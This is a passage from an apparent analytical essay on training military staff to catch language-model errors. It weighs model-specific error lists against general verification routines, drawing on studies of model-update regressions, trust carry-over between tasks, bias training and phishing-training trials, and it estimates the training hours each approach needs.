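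Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time until round 75, when an update raised this to 85 per cent. The update changed Marvin's errors differently for each group of players. In one group, the rule for when Marvin erred stayed the same. In another, the rule became narrower. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, so players who still distrusted all blue squares were safe from its errors. In the last group, Marvin started to make errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

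Players whose updated Marvin made new errors scored lower than players who kept the old, less accurate version. They lost money while they learned a new rule, but their scores settled again once they had worked out where the new errors were. Updates without new errors raised scores.

Staff officers would probably recover more slowly than the players did. The players learned the result of every choice immediately, and a combination of two or three features explained all of Marvin's errors. An officer who accepts a wrong fuel rate may not find out until the move begins, if at all.

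### What an outdated cue costs

Before the update, Marvin is right in 80 rounds out of 100. A player earns 4 cents for accepting a right label, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for computing the label. A player who knows the rule accepts the 80 right labels and computes the other 20, earning 320 cents, or 3.2 cents a round. A player who accepts every label also earns 320 cents on the right ones but loses 320 cents on the wrong ones, and so ends with nothing, the same as a player who computes every label.

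Now suppose the update moves every error outside the old cue. Marvin is wrong in 15 rounds out of 100, and none of them involves a blue square. A player who still follows the cue computes 20 labels that Marvin would have got right. The player accepts the other 80 labels, of which 65 are right and 15 are wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents a round. A newcomer who accepts everything earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents, or 1.0 cent a round.

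| Strategy | Before the update | After, if all errors are inside the old cue | After, if all errors are outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the old cue | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Learn the new errors | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compute everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earnings are in cents per round. In the worst case, the better Marvin cuts the well-informed player's earnings by 94 per cent, to less than those of someone who knows nothing about Marvin. In the best case, a player who never hears of the update loses nothing.

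Most updates probably fall between the two. If f is the share of the new errors that fall outside the old cue, a player who follows the cue earns 3.2 − 3f cents a round. Accepting everything earns 1.0 cent, so in this game an old list is better than no list until f reaches about 0.73. A staff waiting for a new card therefore has some reason to keep using the old one, as long as officers also check a few other lines.

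These sums assume that the original cue was perfect, that the player always follows it and that the player learns nothing from the losses after the update, although real players did learn. The sums also assume that computing never fails, whereas an officer can get a fuel calculation wrong. The two cues on the invented card for the logistics section covered only 61 per cent of the model's errors, so the card's users would have less to lose than the players.

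The ranking also depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong label costs 40 cents instead of 16, the player with the outdated cue loses 3.4 cents a round in the worst case, and the player who accepts everything loses 2.6. Computing everything still earns zero, which is now the best result for anyone who doesn't know the new errors. A fuel total that decides whether the brigade moves on the third day resembles this version of the game. Verification habits are most useful for such figures in the weeks after an update, when nobody has a reliable list of the new errors.

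### The compatibility score

To measure how disruptive an update is, Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

The score is 1 if the new model makes no negative flips, and 0 if it gets wrong every answer the old model got right. In the worst case above, Marvin keeps 65 of its 80 right answers, so C is still fairly high at 65/80, or 0.81, even though the cue has lost nearly all its value.

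The researchers then calculated the score for their models, which predicted reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using two common types of model, and averaged the results of 500 runs. The new model was better in all six comparisons, yet the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model got wrong 60 per cent of the hospital cases that its predecessor had got right. The models' moderate accuracy lowers the scores, because a model that often errs will err on many cases its predecessor got right. Few vendors would also release a model trained on only 200 examples, so these figures are weak evidence of how compatible commercial updates are.

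The score treats all lost answers alike, but some do no harm. Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower kind of compatibility, which requires only that the new system still be right in the cases where a particular user trusted the old one. In the invented test of 1,000 logistics questions, the old model correctly answered 24 of the 60 about cross-country fuel. A new model could get all 24 wrong without harming an officer who works those figures out anyway. The old model also correctly answered 851 of the 890 questions that fitted neither cue. If the new model gets any of those 851 wrong, the officer might accept the error unchecked. Testers comparing two models should count errors of this second kind separately.

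### Right answers that language models lose

An updated language model can also fail on questions the earlier version answered correctly, as happened when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. In the same 2024 study, Echterhoff and colleagues tested an update to Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama, on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent, but the new version failed on 43 per cent of the problems the old one had solved.

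Updates that improved accuracy only slightly usually caused more negative flips. A release note that reports "no change in overall performance" should therefore not reassure a staff that relies on a list of errors. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, 49 per cent of conversation summaries scored lower, although the average score rose slightly. The score measures how much the wording overlaps with a summary written by a person, so some of these changes would make no difference to a reader.

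More recent open-weight models behave in much the same way. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma in five updates. All five raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly, the new versions got between 2.6 per cent (a Qwen update on school mathematics) and 55.2 per cent (a Mistral update on competition mathematics) wrong. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the share was between 25 and 29 per cent for every update. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

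The old model's confidence can help testers warn officers which correct answers an update might lose, but it is a much better guide on some tasks than on others. Sheng and Lu measured confidence as the probability the old model assigned to its own answer. They calculated how often a lost answer had a lower confidence than an answer the new version kept, where 50 per cent would be no better than chance. The figure was 74 to 84 per cent on the multiple-choice exam, 54 to 68 per cent on school mathematics and 44 to 64 per cent on a small set of programming tasks. A fuel estimate is more like the mathematics than the exam, so officers can't assume that an answer will survive an update because the old model's confidence in it was high.

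### Updates to commercial models

Both studies used small open-weight models, with at most nine billion parameters, but most staffs use commercial ones. The evidence on commercial models is more limited but supports the same conclusion.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini and GPT grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with people's. The instructions stayed the same from version to version. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, agreement with people improved, but 5.7 per cent of the grades went from right to wrong. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0 per cent went from right to wrong, and agreement on one set of queries fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical results, so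 chance explains little of such changes.

A different set of instructions, which split each judgement into a list of smaller questions, reduced the loss for GPT-5 Mini to 11.5 per cent and slightly improved overall agreement. At least part of the loss therefore arose because the new model responded differently to instructions that had suited the old one. Some newer versions, for instance, read the grading criteria too strictly. If a logistics section has spent weeks refining a custom GPT, an update can make its saved instructions work less well even if the new model is more capable. The study is a limited guide to staff work because relevance is partly a matter of opinion and the Mini and Flash versions are cheaper than the companies' best models.

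*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tracked several versions of three larger models, GPT, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus, on difficult science problems and counted how often they used a shortcut in place of sound reasoning. The rate fell with each new version of GPT and Gemini Pro but still ranged from 13 to 37 per cent. Claude Opus improved up to version 4.7, then used more shortcuts and scored lower in version 4.8. An instructor who had stopped teaching this error as Claude Opus improved would have had to put it back in the course for version 4.8.

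A tendency can also reverse from one test to another. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms. They report in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) that all eight rated the experts higher on average. In a separate test, the models saw ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the results, and had to bet on either the expert or the algorithm. Most favoured the algorithm, often even when the expert had the better record.

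In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The average gap in the trust ratings had almost disappeared, and the models now rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert. They were also much better at betting on whichever had the stronger record. An instructor who warned intelligence officers in 2024 that language models favour a sensor program's forecast over an experienced analyst's, whatever their records, would have been right about models from three companies. About 18 months later, the warning would have been mostly out of date, so even a widespread error can disappear.

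### Errors that survive a change of model

Other errors outlast the model in which testers first find them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 open-weight models answering questions with more options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

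Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. A shared architecture, or underlying design, added 7.6 points in the second. Accuracy mattered at least as much in the first collection, where more accurate pairs of models gave matching wrong answers more often. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so replacing one with the other would have changed hardly any of the tool's errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

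These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not directly show how many error cues survive a replacement. A cue survives if the new model goes wrong on the same questions, even if it gives different wrong answers. The correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families is closer to what a trainer needs. If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, the false-agreement formula gives a 33 per cent chance that the new model will accept a false claim that the old one accepted. That is more than three times the usual rate, so the old list is still of some use to officers, but two-thirds of the errors on it would be gone.

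### Which cues to keep after an update

An instructor therefore needs to know how widely each cue applies. Some cues apply to only one version of a model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes developers who moved a database-querying application from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 and then to GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.5-preview added unnecessary sorting commands and mixed up column names with operators, problems they had not seen with the earlier versions. A lesson about unnecessary sorting commands would have been useful for as long as the application ran on that version.

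GPT-4.5-preview also had every other problem on the developers' list, which suggests that some cues hold for a whole family of models. Shortcuts also persisted through several versions of GPT and Gemini Pro, which is consistent with this. But the evidence that any cues are specific to one family is weak. Shortcuts appeared in all three families, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed only a little more than models from different companies. On a third task, rating job applicants' résumés, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

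There is better evidence for cues that hold for most language models. In the Colombian law test, even the best model gave some citations that did not support the claim, though the worst did so far more often. An officer can use the cue "this citation may not support the claim" with any of these models, but cannot assume the error is equally common in each. If a new model makes this error a tenth as often, an officer with time for ten checks may want to use fewer of them on references.

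| The cue holds for | Example | After a new version from the same company | After a change of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | Unnecessary sorting commands | Test again before teaching it | Drop it unless a test finds it again |
| One family | Problems shared by successive GPT versions | Keep it for now and test it soon | Test again before teaching it |
| Most models | Citations that do not support the claim | Keep it and measure the new error rate | Keep it and measure the new error rate |

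Testers need to compare several models to learn how widely a cue applies. The cross-country fuel error might come from a widely copied manual that lists only road-march rates, in which case other models probably make it too, or it might be a quirk of one version. Testers can check by putting the same fuel questions to GenAI.mil's three model families, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. If all three fail the same questions, the cue will probably outlast the next update. If only Grok fails, the cue belongs on a card for Grok, with the version number.

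Dropping an old cue takes far less work than finding a new one. Suppose testers put 20 cross-country fuel questions to a new model. If it still had the old error rate of 60 per cent, it would get five or fewer wrong only about once in 600 such tests. A result that good is enough to take the cue off the card. Finding the new model's own errors takes the full set of 1,000 questions, and perhaps others that nobody has thought of yet. The first notice to officers after an update may therefore have to list only the old errors they can stop watching for, with the new errors to follow. Once both lists are ready, the lesson can be short, like the differences training that airlines give pilots who move to another variant of an aircraft they already fly.

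### What updates do to verification habits

The steps of a check stay valid after an update, but Marvin's game did not test whether people keep following them. Its players could press a button that was always right and took no skill to use, so they had no checking habit to maintain.

A better model is the main threat to the habit of checking. If one line in 20 is wrong, an officer who checks ten lines each working day finds an error every two days on average. If an update reduces the rate to one in 200, the officer finds one every 20 days. Months of correct drafts could make staff as trusting as the students who saw GPT-4.5 proved right four times.

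Part of this response is reasonable. In Marvin's game, accepting a label with a probability q of being wrong earns 4 − 20q cents on average, so computing is the better choice only if q is above 0.2. More generally, a check is worth the effort if:

q > gain / (gain + loss)

Here, the gain is what an officer saves by accepting a right answer unchecked, and the loss is the harm from accepting a wrong one. When one line in 20 is wrong, checking is worthwhile if the loss is more than 19 times the gain. When one in 200 is wrong, the loss must be more than 199 times the gain. After an update that reduces errors this much, an officer could sensibly stop checking routine lines, but not the fuel total. Officers who have learned to check everything have no rule for cutting back, and may drop important checks along with trivial ones. A course should therefore teach which checks to keep when errors become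 rare.

Practising a habit can also accidentally teach an error cue. If officers practise source checking on a model that invents many reports, they may learn to search for the title and stop once they find it. That works until an update produces a model that cites real reports for claims they do not contain. The spacecraft experiments support this worry, since students who had seen one kind of failure in training were no better protected against another. Instructors can keep the routine after an update, but they should replace the practice drafts with some from the new model.

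Asking a second model may become a weaker check as models improve, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Two models that were useful checks on each other last year might share more of their remaining errors after both are updated.

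## What a new task does to each kind of training

A staff's work can also change while its model stays the same. The logistics officer might cover for a colleague in the intelligence section and use the model to summarise patrol reports instead of estimating fuel. The card of known errors is still accurate, but most of it doesn't apply to the new work. Checking habits seem more likely to carry over, though an officer who can check a fuel figure may not know how to check a claim about an enemy battalion.

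### Why error cues stay with their task

A failure pattern describes a type of input. For example, "fuel for movement across country" covers some of the questions that a logistics section asks, but not a request to summarise 12 patrol reports, so staff usually get no guidance from it on a new task like this.

A new task reduces the list's coverage if it produces errors that the cues don't fit. In the invented test, two cues covered 61 of the model's 100 errors on 1,000 logistics questions. Suppose the officer now also asks 1,000 questions about intelligence reports, and the model gets 100 of those wrong too. If neither cue fits any of the new errors, the list covers 61 of 200 errors, or about 31 per cent, and it covers none for an officer who asks only about intelligence.

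Cues about the form of an answer apply to more tasks than cues about its subject. For example, with most models, a citation may not support its claim, so that warning is useful for any draft with references.

An instructor might try to extend a narrower cue by teaching what causes the error. Perhaps the model uses road-march fuel rates because they are the most common in the manuals it learned from. If so, it might also assume an enemy tank battalion has its full textbook strength when patrol reports describe heavy losses. The cue "Look for textbook values in unusual conditions" would then work in both sections. But the cause is a guess until testers try the model on intelligence questions. The people who applied a lesson on sociology to moral scenarios made a similar guess, and their predictions got much worse.

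### Trust carried from one task to the next

Without a cue that fits, officers must rely on their general impression of the model, which they probably formed on other work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how much of such an impression people carry over to a new task. They recruited 240 American adults online to do three tasks in random order: finding grammar errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI assistant answer. They then saw the right answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

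Participants carried some of their trust in the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, before it had done any of the new work. If one person ended a task with a rating of 85 and another with 45, the first would start the next task with a rating about 12 points higher. A simpler analysis put the increase at about 4 points for every 10.

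Part of this could reflect lasting differences between people. Those who trusted automation in general gave higher opening ratings, and the researchers' adjustments may not have fully removed that effect. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence of carry-over, because it depended on the random order. It also predicted the next opening rating, as long as the analysis left out participants' own earlier ratings. Some carry-over is reasonable in practice, since a model that does one kind of staff work well may do another well too. It misled people here because the researchers had set the three accuracies separately.

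The effect on behaviour was probably modest. In the study's model of participants' choices, a rating 12 points higher raises the odds of letting the assistant answer by about a quarter. Someone who would otherwise let it answer half the time would do so about 56 per cent of the time. A staff might therefore check intelligence summaries slightly less often because the model had done well on fuel, or distrust sound summaries because it had done badly. Distrust can also spread to other systems. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and colleagues in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Officers who catch an error by Grok might therefore avoid Gemini too.

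Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire gave slightly higher opening ratings, so knowing more about AI did not make them warier. The study did not test a course, but this result is a reason to doubt that general education about AI will lower unjustified trust on a new task.

Within each task, participants changed their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as much as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3 per cent of ratings did not change at all after feedback. On a scale where 1 means changing as much as the formula requires, the figure was 0.49 for all ratings and 0.95 for those that changed. The earlier result had therefore combined many ratings that did not change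 with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount.

The 0.95 leaves out every rating that stayed the same, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Someone whose rating stays at 70 may also have changed their mind slightly. The reanalysis dealt with changes within a task, so it gives no reason to revise the finding about carry-over between tasks.

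If feedback often fails to change officers' expectations at all, they may need examples that are harder to ignore, rather than mainly more examples, as they would if they learned slowly but steadily. Participants changed their ratings more often when the result was a bigger surprise, and during the first three rounds of a task. Those who never changed their ratings in any task ended about 30 points from the assistant's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others. An instructor introducing the model for intelligence work could therefore begin with a few test questions, including one that the model gets badly wrong, and then ask officers to write down how often they now expect it to be right.

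### The three parts of a verification habit

To check a draft, an officer has to notice that a check is needed, know the steps, and know enough about the subject to carry them out. The steps should transfer most easily to a new task. Opening a cited report and reading the relevant passage works much the same way for a patrol report as for a bridge survey.

Whether the officer notices that a draft needs checking depends on what prompted checks in training. If every practice draft was a supply estimate, the officer may have learned to check when a fuel figure appears, and an intelligence summary may not contain one. A rule to check any claim that would change the plan if it were wrong is better because it applies to both kinds of document. But it is harder to follow, since the officer has to know the plan well enough to pick out those claims.

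Subject knowledge carries over least. Suppose the summary places an enemy tank battalion in a certain town and cites two patrol reports. The logistics officer follows every step of source checking, opening both reports and finding the town mentioned in each, and accepts the claim. An experienced intelligence analyst would notice that both patrols had spoken to the same farmer, so the claim has one source instead of two.

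The routines differ in how much they ask of the officer:

| Part of the habit | Checking a cited patrol report | Estimating the battalion's strength independently |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a check is due | The reference is a visible reminder | The officer must see that the number matters |
| Knowing the steps | Same as for a supply estimate | Same as for a supply estimate |
| Knowing the subject | Enough to judge what the report supports | Normal strength, recent losses and likely repairs |

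Source checking should therefore carry over to a new task better than making an independent estimate, the routine that does most to catch omissions. This is a prediction based on how the routines work. The relevant evidence comes from other kinds of training, and most of it concerns whether people notice that a check is due.

### Training against biased judgement

Psychologists have tried for decades to teach people to avoid common errors of judgement, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what they already believe. This bias can affect a fuel estimate, a business decision or a reading of the enemy's intentions, so training against it ought to work across tasks.

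Few researchers have tested whether it does. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that measured the effects of such training at least two weeks later, or on realistic problems outside the training. They found 12, only one of which measured transfer by their standard.

Most of the 12 studies tested a video game, often against a training video. In two experiments by Morewedge and colleagues, with about 190 people in each, a single session with a game or a video reduced several biases, and the effect was still present eight or 12 weeks later. The game usually worked better. In another of the studies, by Rhodes and colleagues, a video taught the definitions of the biases better than the games did, but most of the games reduced the biases more over the first eight weeks. Similarly, an officer who can define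 over-reliance on a language model may still accept a wrong fuel figure from one.

In the one study of transfer, by Sellier and colleagues, 290 participants played a game from the Morewedge experiments. They also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, some of them up to 52 days after the game, without being told that the two were connected. Those who had already played were 19 per cent less likely than those who had not to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. They seem to have done better because their search for supporting evidence was less one-sided.

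Korteling and colleagues suggest that the players may have learned only to look for contrary evidence when someone hands them a hypothesis, without becoming less biased in general. They also treat the result as though only about 19 per cent of the students had shown any transfer, which does not follow from a 19 per cent fall in the rate of bad choices. Their overall conclusion, that there is too little evidence to expect much help in real decisions, is still fair when the evidence is one study.

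For a staff, though, a trick could be enough. Asking what would show the answer wrong is a routine of this kind, and it can improve a plan without curing anyone of confirmation bias. Sellier's result is encouraging because some players apparently used the routine without being told it was due. But a business case comes with most of the facts needed to solve it. A logistics officer reading an intelligence summary would have to know which facts to look for, and the study offers little evidence on that.

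One of the other studies suggests a way to teach people to notice. Aczel and colleagues taught one group the definitions of biases and ways to avoid them, and trained another to recognise analogies between situations in which the same bias occurs. Four weeks later, the training in analogies had improved decisions involving a group of statistical biases, such as ignoring how small a sample is. Of the people trained in analogies for these biases, 58 per cent remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32 per cent of those taught definitions. Such memories are weak evidence, and the training in analogies did not help with other biases. Still, the study gives instructors some reason to put a fuel estimate, an intelligence summary and a personnel report side by side and ask what needs checking in all three.

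### Warning signs or a routine against phishing

The closest comparison between the two kinds of training comes from teaching employees to handle phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. Many employers teach warning signs, such as an odd sender address or an urgent request, which work much like error cues. The alternative is to teach a routine for handling any email that asks for something.

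*Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (Jensen, Dinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of training at an American university. The 355 participants were students, faculty and staff who already received regular guidance on warning signs. Some got more training on warning signs. Others learned to focus on what a message was asking for, consider its context and hold off judgement if it seemed suspicious. The researchers called this mindfulness training, but it was closer to a checking drill than to meditation. *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training* (Robinson) summarises it as stop, think and check, where the check is usually a phone call to confirm that the request is genuine.

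Ten days later, the researchers sent everyone fake phishing emails, some generic and some customised. According to Robinson, about 24 per cent of untrained participants fell for the email, compared with 11.8 per cent of those trained on warning signs and 7.5 per cent of those trained in the routine. The routine group's rate was therefore about 36 per cent lower than the warning-signs group's, close to the 38 per cent that Ryan Wright, one of the researchers, gives in the University of Virginia's *How Mindfulness Can Help Prevent Hacks and Four More Cybersecurity Tips*. With 355 participants, the 4.3-point gap between these two groups represents only a few people, so the exact size of the routine's advantage is uncertain.

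The routine helped most among people who were already confident that they could spot phishing. This is relevant to experienced officers, who may see no need for a check. *Mindfulness and Phishing Resistance* (Greene, 2021) points out the same overconfidence in people who know all the rules and have passed their employer's tests.

Everyone in the trial had some knowledge of warning signs, and Robinson points out that this knowledge is most useful in the "think" step. The trial compared more lessons on warning signs with a routine added to earlier lessons, so it supports teaching a routine to people who already have a list of signs. It does not show that warning signs are useless, and it leaves open how well the routine would work without a list.

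In a later experiment, *Learning not to take the bait*, Nguyen, Jensen and Day (2023) tested the same two kinds of training over a longer period. Participants received fake phishing emails one week and eight weeks after training, and sorted genuine emails from phishing immediately after training and again at ten weeks. About two months on, people trained in the routine were still better at telling genuine emails from phishing and less likely to fall for an attack. They did not do this by rejecting more genuine emails, so the routine improved their judgement rather than just making them suspicious.

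Nguyen and colleagues also had some participants keep practising after they had mastered the material, which is called overlearning. This made them less likely to fall for phishing, though the choice of training mattered more. Nguyen's dissertation, *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, reports an experiment of the same design with 453 undergraduates, in which the ability to tell phishing emails from genuine ones declined at a similar rate after both kinds of training. The routine seems to have given people a lasting advantage without slowing the decline.

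These trials test whether people can handle a new example of a familiar task. Every participant was reading email, and most people know roughly what a normal message from their own university looks like. Making a phone call to check is also easier than deciding whether two patrol reports are independent. The results are therefore good evidence that a routine helps people notice when to check, but weak evidence that a logistics officer could check an intelligence summary.

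### Phishing training in large organisations

Results from workplaces are less encouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the largest randomised trial, in which 19,789 employees of a San Diego health system received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either generic or pointed out the warning signs in the email they had just fallen for. Each kind of page came as text to read or as an interactive version with questions.

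Averaging the trial's results over its ten different emails, with equal weight for each, gives these figures:

| Training page | People who clicked on the link |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Generic, to read | 12.2% |
| Generic, interactive | 11.9% |
| Specific to the email, to read | 12.0% |
| Specific to the email, interactive | 12.1% |

Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, and generic and specific advice worked equally well on average. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while almost 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy.

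The trial mainly shows what happens when people barely take part in training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed less than a quarter of the sessions. Those who completed interactive training were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A staff that sends its officers a web page about model errors can expect similarly little benefit. The trial does not settle the choice between cues and routines, because the generic pages also contained tips for spotting phishing.

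An earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that offering employees voluntary training after they clicked on a phishing email did not improve later detection and may have made it worse. In the group offered training, 801 employees fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. Ho and colleagues take this to mean that the training works mainly as a reminder. If so, it helps with the noticing part of a habit, and a short on-screen reminder might do as much as the lesson. However, the on-screen prompt in the aircraft experiments made no difference.

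*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more favourable results. Over a year of continuous training, the share of employees who fell for fake emails dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to 2.8 per cent in August, then settled at about 4.2 per cent. But in August about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week, and many emails went unread. The San Diego results also show how much such figures can change with the difficulty of the emails, so a fall over time does not by itself show that training worked.

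In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied whether similarity between emails matters, using data from 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a training page. The researchers coded each email for five features, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and measured the overlap between one email and the next as the number of features they shared divided by the number that appeared in either.

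People who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, even after adjustments for their earlier behaviour and lasting differences between them. The increase was 4.1 percentage points if the two emails shared no features and 11.1 points if they had the same ones. A successful lesson on warning signs should produce the opposite pattern, because it should help most when the same signs come up again. Some of this pattern may arise because people who are always drawn to urgent requests will click on two urgent emails in a row whatever they learn in between. Hydari and colleagues accept that their method may not remove all such differences, and estimate that the true average effect of an earlier click is between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

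The design of the training page seemed to matter too. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email were followed by slightly more repeat clicking. Pages that explained how the email had exploited people's feelings or mental shortcuts, and told them how to report a suspicious message, were followed by almost none. The university trials also favoured a clear action over a list of signs. But nobody assigned the pages at random, and 17 emails are too few to separate the effects of their features. For instance, the pages about feelings and shortcuts followed only emails that appealed to curiosity, and clicking on those emails was less likely to lead to another click in any case.

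### Testing which part of the habit fails

None of these studies had people apply a checking routine from one professional task to another that required different expert knowledge. A staff could test this with a reliance drill. Officers who had trained only on supply estimates would receive the same intelligence summary, with some planted errors and many correct claims. One group would get the summary alone. Another would also get a reminder to check any claim that would change the plan. A third would get the reminder and a page of background from the intelligence section, covering the enemy's recent losses and which reports came from the same source.

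If the reminder alone greatly improved the results, the officers knew how to check but had not noticed that they should. They would need practice on more varied drafts. If only the group with the background page improved, more practice in checking would probably achieve little. The logistics officer would do better to ask an intelligence analyst to check the most important claims.

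## What each kind of training costs in hours and in decision speed

Teaching staff one model's known errors saves minutes on each decision compared with teaching checks that work with any model, but it needs more upkeep because somebody has to keep replacing the error cues. A general check can take up two people's time, as when a logistics officer asks an intelligence analyst to check a claim. A commander choosing between the two kinds of training has to count the time added to each decision, the hours officers spend in the first course, and the hours needed to keep the training current after each model update.

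### Current courses

The shortest current US course takes about 45 minutes online, and all marines must complete it by the end of 2026. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), it emphasises "awareness rather than technical expertise" and should leave marines wanting to keep experimenting with AI so that they can work faster. They take it only once, even if the models change.

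Staff colleges spend longer on training. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) describes a three-day module for mid-career officers at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes an elective in which 130 students learned how language models work and then built AI agents for their next units. In the National Guard, each state arranges its own training (*Smarter Tools, Smarter Force*, National Guard Magazine, 2026).

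| Course | Length | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps basic course | 45 minutes | Basic concepts and uses of AI |
| School of Advanced Military Studies | 10.5 classroom hours | Theory, ethics, using the tools, leading units that use them |
| Michigan National Guard | Three days | Two days for leaders, one of practical work |
| Command and General Staff College elective | 48 hours | How language models work, building agents |

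These courses mainly aim to get people to use AI and use it well. The published descriptions mention neither a list of one model's errors nor drills in checking. The Department of War says its free training for GenAI.mil is likewise "designed to build confidence in using AI". Confidence helps an officer who throws away good drafts, but it could worsen over-reliance in one who already accepts too much of what the model writes.

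The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* reports that instructors at an Air Force workshop said members remain accountable for verifying outputs. In the aircraft simulation described earlier, telling students that they must verify did not reliably reduce their errors, so this reminder may do little without practice. Lieutenant Colonel Kelly Ihme's courses for the Guard come closer to teaching verification habits. Ihme teaches strategies that apply across AI systems and, in an advanced course, seven questions for users to ask themselves as they work.

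Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that a defence intelligence training board was working on "very basic" requirements, which may become a common minimum.

Experimenters have taught error cues in much less time than a staff college spends on AI. The air traffic volunteers saw three slides and kept a card, and Mozannar and colleagues used ten short lessons for traffic lights and seven for exam questions. But the engineering students in the spacecraft experiment needed four hours to learn to find faults without their aid. Officers who already know how to calculate fuel could skip most of that training. A full day is therefore a reasonable guess for a course in checking, though no experiment has established how long officers need.

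### Keeping the training current

If 1,000 officers take a one-hour refresher on error cues after each monthly model update, the refreshers take 12,000 hours a year in total. A course in checking might instead take each officer eight hours once, followed by a two-hour refresher each year. Officers could also take the checking course and spend five minutes a month reading a new card of known errors.

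| Training for 1,000 officers | First year | Each later year | Total for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour refresher on error cues every month | 12,000 hours | 12,000 hours | 36,000 hours |
| Checking course and yearly refresher | 8,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 12,000 hours |
| Checking course, yearly refresher and monthly card | 9,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 15,000 hours |

On these figures, three years of training in checking take as long as one year of refreshers on error cues. The length of the refresher matters most. Cutting it from an hour to ten minutes would bring the total to 2,000 staff hours a year, the same as the yearly refresher in checking. Lessons on error cues therefore take a lot of time only when a staff gathers everyone in a classroom for changes that would fit on a card.

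The comparison favors the checking course because it assumes that no officers leave and that two hours of refresher training a year are enough to maintain the habit. If a third of the officers left each year and their replacements took the full course, each later year would take 4,000 hours instead of 2,000. A yearly refresher may not be enough either, since in the phishing experiment with undergraduates, the ability to tell genuine emails from false ones declined within ten weeks. Two hours every quarter would require 8,000 hours a year, which is still less than the monthly hour on cues.

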